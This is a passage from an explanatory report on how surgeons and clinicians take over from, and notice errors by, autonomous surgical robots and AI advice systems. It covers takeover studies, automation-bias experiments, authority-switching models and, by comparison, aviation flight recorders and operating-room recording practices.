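Clinicians also had trouble using the AI's advice on its own. The AI tended to move the wire back and forth and rotate it repeatedly before advancing it, and the display presented each small movement as a recommendation. Clinicians found this confusing and hard to follow while watching the X-ray, and several seem to have largely ignored the advice after an initial attempt. Fischer and colleagues suggest showing the AI's overall goal instead, for example with an arrow at the tip of the wire. This would also help a clinician decide whether to intervene, because she could see that the AI was steering toward the wrong artery before the wire got there.

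### How clinicians took control back

A clinician held down a red button to delegate control to the robot. The button worked like a hold-to-run control, which stops a machine when released, except that letting go also returned control to the clinician.

In the version that left the timing to the clinician, the researchers recorded where the wire was each time she pressed or released the button. Most presses came near the start, in the aortic arch. Others came around a difficult fork where the wire tends to enter the artery to the arm, often after the clinician had failed to get past it herself. Many releases came around the same fork, including just inside the artery to the arm, and another group came inside the internal carotid artery when the target was the external carotid.

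Clinicians therefore often took over after the AI had entered the wrong branch. That was reasonable in the experiment, because a wrong turn in a plastic artery delays the procedure by a few seconds. In a patient, the wire can tear or perforate the vessel. Fischer and colleagues cite rates during thrombectomy of 1% for perforation and 2% for dissection (a tear in the vessel's lining). A clinician treating a patient would probably release the button sooner or delegate less often.

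Some participants also complained that the AI had left the wire in an awkward position when they took over, so they had extra work to do before they could continue. The button returned control reliably, but it could not undo the AI's last few movements. The pilots at Nagoya faced a far more dangerous version of this problem.

The plastic model had no blood flow, pulse or stretching vessel walls, its friction was unrealistic, and it reproduced only one patient's anatomy. These differences from a real patient could all change how the wire moves and how well the AI performs, and could make errors harder for the clinician to notice. The study does not report how long clinicians took to release the button after the AI first went wrong, so we cannot check whether they could meet the time limit for an override in a patient.

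These limitations are common in the field. Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 62% of the studies used physical models, 19% simulation and 19% tissue outside the body. The reviewers excluded 41 other papers at the final stage because the papers reported nothing about human factors, so many researchers develop these robots without publishing how people work with them.

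### A robot that asks for help

In the guidewire study, the clinician decided when to take over. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* tests software that requests a takeover when it predicts the robot will fail. A da Vinci research robot tried to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a target shape, and a person took the controls and finished the task if the software predicted failure.

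The prediction relies on five neural networks. All five learned from the same simulated examples, but each started from different random settings. At each step, each network proposes a movement, and the robot uses the average. The software measures how much the proposals differ. For the position of the gripper, this is the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert p_i - \bar{p}\rVert^2$$

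Here $p_i$ is the change in position that network $i$ proposes and $\bar{p}$ is the average. A similar calculation measures disagreement about rotation.

The change in disagreement between the networks over the first step was a much better guide to when the robot should ask for help than the amount of disagreement, which was similar in successful and failed attempts. In successful attempts, disagreement usually fell as the robot began to move.

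The researchers used 30 trials to set a threshold for this change. For position, the threshold was −0.310. If the variance fell from 1.0 to 0.6, a change of −0.4, the robot would continue, but if it fell only to 0.8, a change of −0.2, the robot would request help. The researchers then ran 40 more trials, of which 21 would have failed without a person's help.

| Signal | Failures the robot missed | Unnecessary requests |
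|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 4 of 19 (21.1%) |
| Rotation | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 8 of 19 (42.1%) |
| Either one | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |

With the position signal, the robot and the person together succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. The reported 78.9% rate of autonomous work covers only the 19 trials that needed no help, 15 of which were successes. Of all 40 trials, the robot worked without a person in 17, including the two failures it missed.

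The best choice of signal depends on how much harm an unnecessary request does. The paper treats such a request as harmful because it can distract someone who is needed elsewhere, perhaps by another patient. Let $q$ be the probability that an unnecessary request causes a failure elsewhere. The expected number of failures is then $2 + 4q$ if only the position signal can trigger a request and $1 + 9q$ if either signal can. These are equal when $q = 0.2$. If the surgeon is already at the console with nothing else to do, $q$ is close to zero and it is better to let either signal trigger a request. If she is supervising several robots, the position signal alone may be safer.

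The proportion of unnecessary requests would probably be much higher in ordinary use, because the researchers included many difficult cases. If a robot needed help in only 50 of 1,000 manipulations, then at the position signal's error rates it would correctly ask for help about 45 times, miss about 5 failures, and ask unnecessarily about 200 times. Roughly four in five requests would be false alarms. A surgeon who receives that many may start returning control to the robot without looking closely.

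The threshold also did not transfer well to a new task. When a person controlled one arm and the software controlled the other, the robot requested help in 7 of 10 trials based on the position signal, although only one trial required it. The rotation signal produced no errors in the same trials, although it had previously performed worse than the position signal. A hospital could not assume that a threshold set for one procedure would work for another.

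### Choosing who starts the takeover

When the robot asks a person to take over at the first step, she starts with nearly undisturbed tissue, before the robot has pulled it far in the wrong direction. This is a big advantage over the takeovers in the guidewire study, since a surgeon who waits until she sees an error usually has to deal with its consequences as well. In the tissue experiment, the person completed the task every time the robot asked.

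A test at the first step can detect a bad start, such as a poor grip or an unusually shaped piece of tissue, but not a later problem, such as a vessel that starts bleeding halfway through the pull. Repeating the test at every step might help, but the researchers set their threshold for the first step, and it might not work later. The networks can also produce the same wrong movement, because they all learned from the same examples. The robot then makes the mistake without any sign of uncertainty, and only a person watching can stop it.

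So the surgeon should be able to take over whether or not the robot has requested it. But a surgeon who expects a request may stop watching. If the robot misses 2 of 21 failures and an attentive surgeon would catch half of those, together they miss only 1. If she is answering messages on another screen because she relies on the requests, they still miss 2. Testing the robot and the surgeon separately would not reveal this effect.

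Control can also shift gradually. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, describes a form of shared control that blends the surgeon's commands with those of a robot called STAR, according to how certain the software is. This could avoid a sudden handover. But if the robot has more influence when the software is more certain, the surgeon's correction will have the least effect when the software is wrong but highly certain. A blended system would need a way for the surgeon to take full control regardless of the software's certainty.

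### A mathematical model of switching control

Even if a surgeon can take over at any moment, she has to turn her attention to the task to do so, and the changeover itself can go wrong. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model when taking over is worthwhile. Their model divides time into steps, and either the human or the machine has control at each step.

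Suppose the machine has control. Let $V_A$ be the expected future cost if it keeps control and $V_H$ the expected future cost if the human has it. Cost here can include poor performance, effort and risk. The advantage of human control is

$$D = V_A - V_H$$

Taking over costs the human $H$, and asking her to take over costs the machine $A$. If she tries to take over without being asked, control passes to her with probability $p$. If both agree to the change, it always does. There are three choices worth comparing:

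| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | $V_A$ |
| Override without a request | $pV_H + (1-p)V_A + H$ |
| Hand over by agreement | $V_H + H + A$ |

Overriding is cheaper than doing nothing when $pD$ is greater than $H$, or in other words when

$$D > \frac{H}{p}$$

For example, let $H = 2$, $A = 10$ and $D = 6$, in arbitrary units.

| $p$ | Threshold $H/p$ | Expected saving $pD$ | Saving after paying $H$ |
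|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

When $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 10 to 2.5. The machine performs equally badly in every row, but under the model, it should stay in control when $p = 0.2$. Handing over by agreement would not help in this example, because the drawback (12) would exceed the benefit (6).

If requests impose little burden, an agreed handover can be better than an override. Overriding without a request can be the least burdensome choice only if $p$ is at least $H/(H+A)$. With $H = 2$ and $p = 0.2$, this requires $A$ to be at least 8. There is little reason to rely on an override that rarely works if the machine can request a handover.

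The published switching rule seems to contain a mistake in this situation. With $H = 2$, $p = 0.2$ and $A = 1$, it recommends an agreed handover once $D$ exceeds $A/(1-p) = 1.25$. But the handover costs $H + A = 3$, so it isn't worthwhile until $D$ exceeds 3. The proof compares an agreed handover with an override, but not with leaving the machine in control.

This paper defines $p$ as the human's propensity to override, which depends on things like trust and workload. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses the same equations but defines $p$ as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given possible delays or other obstacles in the system. The second definition fits the equations better, because the human incurs $H$ even when control doesn't change. A surgeon who presses a faulty button would incur $H$, but one who never tries to take over would not.

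The two definitions lead to different remedies. If $p$ is low because the button is unreliable, the manufacturer should fix it. If $p$ is low because the surgeon is tired or trusts the robot too much, an alert or a rest might help. In either case, the high threshold does not justify leaving a badly performing surgical robot in control.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule in a simulation of a drone descending to a set height, with a simulated human. The total penalty (lower is better) was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although Banik and Hovakimyan claim 35% and 47% in their conclusion. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. That rule ignored the penalties for switching control, and a surgical robot that hands over at every small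 deviation could have the same problem.

### Which assumptions fail in surgery

In the model, the human and the machine both act to minimise the same cost. Surgeons often override a robot because its goal is wrong or its software leaves out something important. TSolution One, for example, cannot distinguish a tendon from bone. If a robot left tendon damage out of its calculation of $D$, it would calculate little advantage in human control when the surgeon most needed it.

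The model also assumes that $p$ is known. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it from experience, as the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions when the machine had control and had not asked for help. If a surgeon overrides a robot on 3 of 10 such occasions, the estimate is 0.3. But if nothing went wrong on the other seven, a low estimate may only mean that the robot was working well. They suggest that if $p$ is consistently high, the human may be intervening too much and may need to trust the machine more. In an operating room, it would be wise to check whether the surgeon was right to intervene before drawing that conclusion.

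The probability of an override also depends on what the surgeon can see. In the paper's drone example, $p$ changes over time on a fixed schedule, and the researchers leave a $p$ that varies with the state of the system to later work. In surgery, a hidden error can be very harmful and very unlikely to prompt an override, as when the kidney robot cuts into a tumour that its supervisor can't see. An average value of $p$ would overstate how well the surgeon guards against such errors.

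Some harms are also permanent. In the version of the model that gives simple formulas, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target, and either controller can reduce it by moving back toward the target. That is reasonable for a drone at the wrong height, but a robot that has cut an artery cannot repair it by moving back. Near an artery, a fixed minimum distance or a lower speed limit is safer than a calculation that weighs a small chance of severe bleeding against the effort of taking over.

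In the model, once the human has control, the machine cannot take it back without her agreement, which would suit surgery well. A robot that returns to its original task after a spoken correction would lack this protection.

However, the model does not include an option to stop. Either the human or the machine must be in control at every step, but a surgeon who sees a robot going wrong often wants it to hold still while she works out what happened. A stopped state would need its own penalty, which would be small for a robot holding a piece of tissue but would rise every minute for one that had stopped with the kidney's blood supply clamped.

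## Whether surgeons notice when the system is wrong

A surgeon will stop a robot or reject its plan only if she realises that something is wrong, and automation bias makes her less likely to notice. Clinicians often accept bad advice that researchers deliberately give them, although similar advisory systems can also improve their decisions.

### Surgeons and wrong incision lines

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons in an experiment published in the journal *Surgical Endoscopy*. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons, 19 surgeons judged 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Overlays on the frames imitated an AI's suggestions of where to cut, but no AI had produced them.

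The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, and 65.4% of all their decisions were right. Together, these percentages imply about 160 decisions on correct overlays:

| Overlay | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Incorrect | 43 | 28 | 71 |

The surgeons were not simply deferring to the machine, because they accepted 60.6% of the bad advice but also rejected almost a quarter of the good advice. Their acceptance rates for good and bad advice were only 16 percentage points apart, so they had trouble telling a good line from a bad one. Someone who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were.

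The surgeons rejected 28 bad lines and 37 good ones. Their checking was still worthwhile if a wrong cut does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection. Following a bad line could lead to a cut bile duct, whereas a surgeon who rejects a good line can choose her own.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study this kind of judgement, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general willingness to accept. It assumes that good lines look better than bad ones on average, but that impressions vary. The measure of ability, $d'$, is

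$$d' = z(0.769) - z(0.606) \approx 0.74 - 0.27 = 0.47$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 would mean that the surgeons could not tell the difference at all. At 0.47, a surgeon who saw a correct and an incorrect line side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time.

A surgeon with the same ability to tell correct lines from incorrect ones, but no bias towards accepting, would still accept about 41% of the incorrect lines. So deference explains roughly 20 of the 61 percentage points, and difficulty telling the lines apart explains the rest. This estimate is rough because it treats 19 surgeons as one, but it suggests that making surgeons more sceptical would solve only part of the problem and would also make them reject more good advice.

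STITCHES does not report how the researchers defined "incorrect", what happened in each of the experiment's two phases, or whether experience helped. The definition matters because accepting a line a few millimetres from the ideal one may be harmless, while accepting one across the bile duct could injure the patient for life.

### From still frames to live surgery

In a real operation, a surgeon who doubts a suggested line can move the camera, pull the tissue aside or begin with a shallow cut. The surgeons in the experiment saw only still frames and couldn't do any of this, so the experiment may exaggerate how often a wrong suggestion would lead to a wrong cut. It may also understate it, because they didn't have to deal with a bleeding patient at the same time.

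Time pressure probably makes bad advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. Under time pressure, relying on the AI appeared to reduce the experts' performance more, although wrong AI advice did not overturn correct judgements more often.

The mock overlays were also wrong unusually often, in about 31% of the decisions. Surgeons would soon stop trusting a real system with that many errors. A better system would make fewer errors, but surgeons would have less reason to check each suggestion, so they could catch a smaller proportion of the errors.

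A trial in live operations may answer some of these questions. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes a randomised study with 70 participants. One AI model colours safe areas of the surgical view green and unsafe areas red, and another gives feedback in text. According to Syfrah's listing of the trial, surgeons can ask to switch between the models or turn them off at any time. Data on when they do so, and whether the AI was wrong at that moment, would be useful.

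### Radiologists and wrong advice

Radiology has better evidence on how experience affects automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which presumably built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

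| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would not find out who could catch the AI's errors.

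The experiment did not include readings without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging points out, so some of the wrong ratings may reflect difficult images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times.

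An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median proportion of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A surgical overlay that failed to colour an artery could have the same effect by drawing the surgeon's eyes to the structures it did colour.

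### An overlay that helped surgeons

Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, found that an AI overlay made surgeons' choices safer in gastrectomy, the removal of all or part of the stomach. The AI coloured the pancreas and three blood vessels, and the surgeons decided for themselves where to cut.

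Twenty surgeons took part. Most had little experience as the main operator, with a median of three gastrectomies. For each of four cases, they watched a short video and drew an incision line on a still image. They then watched the same video with the AI overlay and drew another line. Three expert surgeons rated each line from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal), without knowing which lines the AI had influenced.

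The odds of an unsafe line, one rated 1 or 2, were 75% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). For example, if 40% of the unassisted lines had been unsafe, about 14% would have been unsafe with AI. The average rating also rose by 0.64 points.

Part of this improvement may have come from seeing the case twice, because the surgeons always drew the line first without AI and then with it. Ishibayashi and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by having each surgeon watch three videos with AI and three different ones without. The surgeons stopped each video when they identified the common hepatic artery, which they did an average of 9.5 seconds sooner with AI. They found the right artery every time, with and without AI, so the experiment could not show whether AI prevented mistakes.

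The AI helped even though it outlined the artery poorly. The overlap between its outline and an expert's was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. A surgeon can still use a rough outline to see where to look, then find the edge of the artery herself.

### How the same kind of system can help and mislead

Advice that is usually right can improve average performance even if people handle its errors badly. Let $p$ be the proportion of cases in which the AI is right, $r$ the clinician's accuracy in those cases, and $w$ her accuracy when the AI is wrong. Her overall accuracy with AI is

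$$pr + (1-p)w$$

In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI was right ($r$) and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong ($w$). Suppose, for illustration, that they would have been right 75% of the time without AI. The AI would then improve their average accuracy if it was right in more than about 80% of cases. If it was right in 95%, their accuracy would rise to 80.5%. But in the other 5%, they would be right less than half the time, and some of those patients would have had a correct reading without the AI.

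Aubreville found both effects in the same experiment. AI improved the pathology experts' overall performance, but there was also a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a larger study, a randomised trial of breast screening in more than 105,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

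Averages can mislead in surgery because errors differ so much in severity. An AI that slightly improves 95 incisions and causes one bile duct injury may raise the average rating while making the operation more dangerous. Ishibayashi and colleagues did not separately report what surgeons did when the overlay was wrong, so their results do not contradict those of Morais and colleagues.

Whether surgeons notice an error may also depend on the type of advice. A surgeon can use an overlay that colours the pancreas to check her own plan, but to check a suggested incision she has to work out the anatomy herself. The review *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* describes a study at Oita University in which marking anatomical landmarks during gallbladder surgery helped both beginners and experts. That study used only cases with mild inflammation, in which the anatomy is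 easier to see. A fairer test would show surgeons the same difficult frames with either coloured anatomy or a suggested incision line, and include errors in both.

### Asking for the surgeon's judgement first

Researchers have tested several remedies for automation bias with radiologists and other physicians. The most promising seems to be asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on software that marks suspicious areas in mammograms. In that research, a poorly performing system did more harm when radiologists saw its marks from the start than when they used it for a second look.

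Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used this order with ten radiology residents. The residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the AI's output alongside their original ratings and changed 9.7% of the ratings. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, residents rated 72.0% as suspicious without AI and 82.3% with it. The study had no group that looked again without AI, so some of this gain could have come from the second look.

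Making a judgment before seeing the AI's output does not remove the bias, since the pathologists in Aubreville's experiment had also made independent estimates. But it takes little extra effort when a surgeon is planning an incision. She could draw her line on the screen before the software displayed its own, then look again if the two differed widely. The surgeons in Ishibayashi and colleagues' study worked in this order, but the study did not compare it with showing the AI's output first.

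### Explanations, warnings and uncertainty

Explaining the AI's advice seems to do little to help radiologists notice when it is wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues analysed 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, in which the AI's suggestion was wrong 27% of the time. Some radiologists could see a heat map of the areas that had supposedly influenced the AI, and others also saw numerical details about the case. In a second study, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses or both. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever explanation or video they had seen.

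An explanation such as a heat map may even make a wrong suggestion more convincing, because it directs attention to the area that most influenced the AI's output. General warnings don't reliably prevent this either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

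According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output. This could be more useful than a general warning because it would tell a surgeon which suggestions to check. But like a robot's requests for help, it depends on the system being less certain when it is wrong. An overlay that displayed "95%" over a wrong incision would probably make the surgeon less likely to notice the error. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

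Wrong numbers can mislead people just as wrong categories can. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents saw an AI's estimate of the risk that a breast abnormality was cancer. They chose the right management in 84.0% of readings when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Residents early in their training were most affected. The estimates described the patient's risk, not the AI's uncertainty, so the experiment did not test Dratsch's proposal.

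### Training with errors and requiring confirmation

Physicians with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six cases after 20 hours of such training. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions and were free to reject them. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the group whose suggestions had no errors and 73.3% in the group whose suggestions had errors planted in three cases. Both groups had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

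Training with planted errors is more specific, because clinicians would practise catching the mistakes that a particular system makes. The ten practice cases in the mammography experiment gave radiologists no such practice, because every suggestion was right. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with three wrong suggestions among the ten practice cases and tell the radiologists afterwards which ones they had missed. Practice cases for surgeons should include both subtle and obvious errors, with enough correct suggestions that surgeons don't learn to reject everything.

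The gallbladder experiment gives little reason to rely on confirmation prompts, the easiest remedy to build into a device. The surgeons had to accept or reject each overlay, which is a form of confirmation, and they still accepted most of the wrong ones. A second prompt for surgeons to confirm that they are sure might not help much either, because Aubreville found that experts who felt more confident during AI-assisted decisions also relied more on the AI.

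Confirmation might work better if the surgeon had to do part of the checking. For instance, before approving an incision near the bile duct, she could be required to mark the duct on the image without seeing where the AI had marked it. If her mark fell on the proposed cutting path, the robot would not start.

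## Flight recorders and the records kept in operating rooms

To work out why a surgeon did or didn't stop a robot, an investigator has to know what the robot was doing, what the surgeon could see and which of them acted first. In an airline accident, two recorders built to survive the crash usually hold much of the equivalent information. An investigator looking into a robotic operation has to piece it together from records that different organisations keep for different reasons, and some of it may not exist.

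### What an airliner has to record

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements from the aircraft's systems, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. The US regulation on flight data recorders, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists the required measurements, beginning with time, altitude, airspeed and heading. They also include the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces, so investigators can compare a pilot's commands with the aircraft's response.

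The recorder also has to store the modes of the automatic flight control system and whether it is engaged. Without the mode, a recording of the Nagoya flight would not show why the stabiliser was moving against the pilot. Investigators must also be able to line up the data with the voice recording. One way is to store when a pilot presses the radio button, because the voice recorder picks up the same transmissions.

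Besides speech, the voice recorder captures engine noise, warnings and the clicks of switches, which help investigators work out when things happened. Until recently, US rules required it to keep only the last two hours. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises this to 25 hours for new aircraft. It covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, and the deadlines for smaller aircraft are in February 2027 and February 2029, depending on weight. A 2024 Act of Congress also requires airlines to refit existing airliners by May 2030, so many of these will carry two-hour recorders for some years.

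The change matters because a voice recorder keeps running after an incident and records over its oldest material. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 ft and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline realised how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and later counted at least 14 more.

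A successful override is especially easy to lose in this way. The crew corrects the problem and carries on, and nobody removes the recorder.

### One recording from Lion Air 610

On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down and the pilots repeatedly trimmed it back up. Searchers recovered the data recorder three days after the crash and the voice recorder after eleven weeks. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau helped the Indonesian investigators download and analyse both.

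The data recorder stored 1,790 different measurements. The table shows three of them during two parts of the flight. A lower stabiliser value means more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down command | Pilot's nose-up command | Stabiliser afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | 6 s | | 4.7 |
| 23:25:46 | | Captain, 7 s and then 1 s | 6.3 |
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | | First officer, 1 s | 3.5 |
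| 23:31:15 | 3 s | | 2.9 |
| 23:31:17 | | First officer, 1 s and then 4 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | | First officer, 2 s | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | | 0.3 |

At 23:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. In the previous five minutes, the automatic system had trimmed nose-down 21 times, for about 95 seconds in total, and the captain had trimmed nose-up for about 120 seconds, roughly offsetting it. From 23:31:00 to 23:31:48, the automatic commands totalled 23 seconds and the first officer's only 10. The first officer was also pulling on the column, with a force that rose from 65 lb to 93 lb (about 29 to 42 kg), but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 ft a minute.

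The number of overrides would have been similar before and after the handover, because both pilots kept countering the automatic commands. The investigators could distinguish the two periods because the recorder stored how long each command lasted and the stabiliser's resulting position.

The data do not show why the first officer trimmed less. The voice recording helps a little, because it shows that he had spent much of the flight reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed while the captain flew.

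The flight data recorder also held the previous day's flight, whose crew had cut the power to the trim motor. Investigators could tell because the automatic system twice commanded nose-down trim and the stabiliser didn't move. They can therefore infer an override from a command with no response, even if the recorder doesn't store the switch's position. The voice recorder held just over two hours, too little to cover both flights in full. A 25-hour recorder would have kept the earlier crew's discussion of how they solved the problem.

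### Who may use the recordings

After an accident in the United States, the NTSB usually takes the voice recorder and reads it in its own laboratory. The FAA can get the recording from the NTSB, or take the recorder if the NTSB isn't investigating. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a voice recording to fine a pilot or act against a pilot's certificate. Many other countries follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, under which investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

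These rules protect pilots from the regulator, but not from everyone else. The FAA returns the recorder to its owner, usually the airline, and has no control over what the owner does with the recording. Of the 114 submissions on the 25-hour proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Some pilots feared that employers could search earlier, unrelated flights for reasons to discipline them. Others expected crews to speak less openly, which could make flying less safe. One pilots' union complained that some countries use recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13.

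The FAA decided that the benefit to investigators outweighed these concerns. It said pilots should discuss with the airlines how recordings outside the FAA's possession are handled, which leaves the objection about employers largely unanswered.

Recordings are also no use if nobody knows that something went wrong. Pilots can report their own near-misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a good reason to report incidents that nobody else noticed.

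### What remains after a robotic operation

Robotic operations have no single record equivalent to a flight recorder's. The table lists the usual sources, although practice varies between hospitals and devices.

| Record | Who usually has it | Clock | Would an override appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's internal log | The manufacturer, or the hospital with the manufacturer's help | The robot's own | Probably, as a stop or a change of mode, but without the surgeon's reason |
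| Video from the surgical camera | The hospital or the surgeon, if anyone saved it | The video recorder's own | The instrument's movement would, but not the command |
| Clinical record | The hospital | Times that staff enter, often afterwards | Only if someone wrote it down |
| Anaesthesia record | The hospital | The monitor's or the hospital network's | Only indirectly, for example as a change in blood pressure |
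| Adverse-event report | The FDA and the manufacturer, with an edited public copy | Often just the date | Only if the person reporting it mentioned it |

Video is the easiest of these records to lose. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* describes recording as a low priority for overworked surgical staff. An override that prevents an injury may also leave no trace outside the robot's log, because the surgeon has little reason to mention it in her notes and nobody files a report.

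Disagreement between clocks can change what appears to have caused an injury. Suppose the robot's log shows a stop command at 10:15:07, and the video shows the instrument touching an artery at 10:15:05. The surgeon seems to have reacted two seconds too late. But if the video clock is four seconds behind the robot's, the instrument touched the artery at 10:15:09, two seconds after the stop command, and the investigator should ask why the robot kept moving.

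An investigator can sometimes correct for this by finding an event that appears in both records, such as the surgeon switching on the cutting current. This works only if both records are detailed enough. An investigator can't use a handwritten note that the surgeon "took over at about 10:15" to resolve a difference of two seconds.

### The da Vinci recorder and the operating-room black box

Researchers have built better recorders for surgery, mainly to measure and teach skill. *Training in robotic surgery, replicating the airline industry* (Collins and Wisz, 2019) describes one, the dVLogger, which takes data directly from the da Vinci robot. A team led by the urologist Andrew Hung used it to calculate measures of surgeons' performance automatically. The team reported that these measures reflected the skill they were supposed to measure (construct validity) and agreed with an existing way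 of assessing it (concurrent validity).

Data like these could show exactly how an instrument moved before an injury. They are less useful as a model for recording overrides, because the surgeon commands every movement of a da Vinci and there are no automated commands for her to override. A recorder for a robot that cuts by itself would need to capture both the robot's commands and the surgeon's, as the recorder on Lion Air 610 did for the automated system and the pilots.

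The operating-room black box, developed by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, records the whole room. *Smart Operating Room in Digestive Surgery* (Laterza, Marchegiani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of cameras, microphones and data recorders that captures and synchronises several streams of information. Synchronising them avoids some of the problems with clocks. Collins and Wisz date the system's arrival to 2018, 65 years after the first flight recorder.

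Analysts who reviewed its recordings found a median of 20 errors and 8 events per operation. In such studies, an error is usually a lapse in technique, such as pulling too hard, and an event is a consequence, such as bleeding. Other studies found that distractions such as alarms, doors opening and irrelevant conversation were very common. Researchers also used the system to check whether teams completed their safety checklists and whether staff protected themselves from radiation during X-ray-guided procedures. In the radiation study, they found staff standing in poor positions and using shields incorrectly.

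These findings help explain why staff object to being recorded. If a typical operation contains 20 errors, a recording of almost any operation that ends badly will show errors that a lawyer or employer could criticise, even if they had nothing to do with the outcome. Chicago Booth also reports that surgeons are reluctant to show their imperfect work.

Laterza and colleagues say recordings made for quality improvement or research would be protected from litigation, but a judge might still ask the hospital for the video after a serious injury. They recommend removing details that identify patients and staff, and describe efforts to develop a clear consent process for patients. The rules are still under discussion. The Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026), an agenda for a July 2026 meeting on robotic surgery, lists the governance of black boxes "as a learning system"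 among its topics.

Recordings with identities removed are more useful for research than for investigation. A hospital can learn from them that alarms distract surgeons, but an investigator explaining one patient's injury has to match the recording to that patient, the robot and its software. A hospital that wants to use recordings for both purposes could keep an identifiable copy for a limited time, with strict rules on access, and a permanent copy without names.

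### What reports to the FDA can establish

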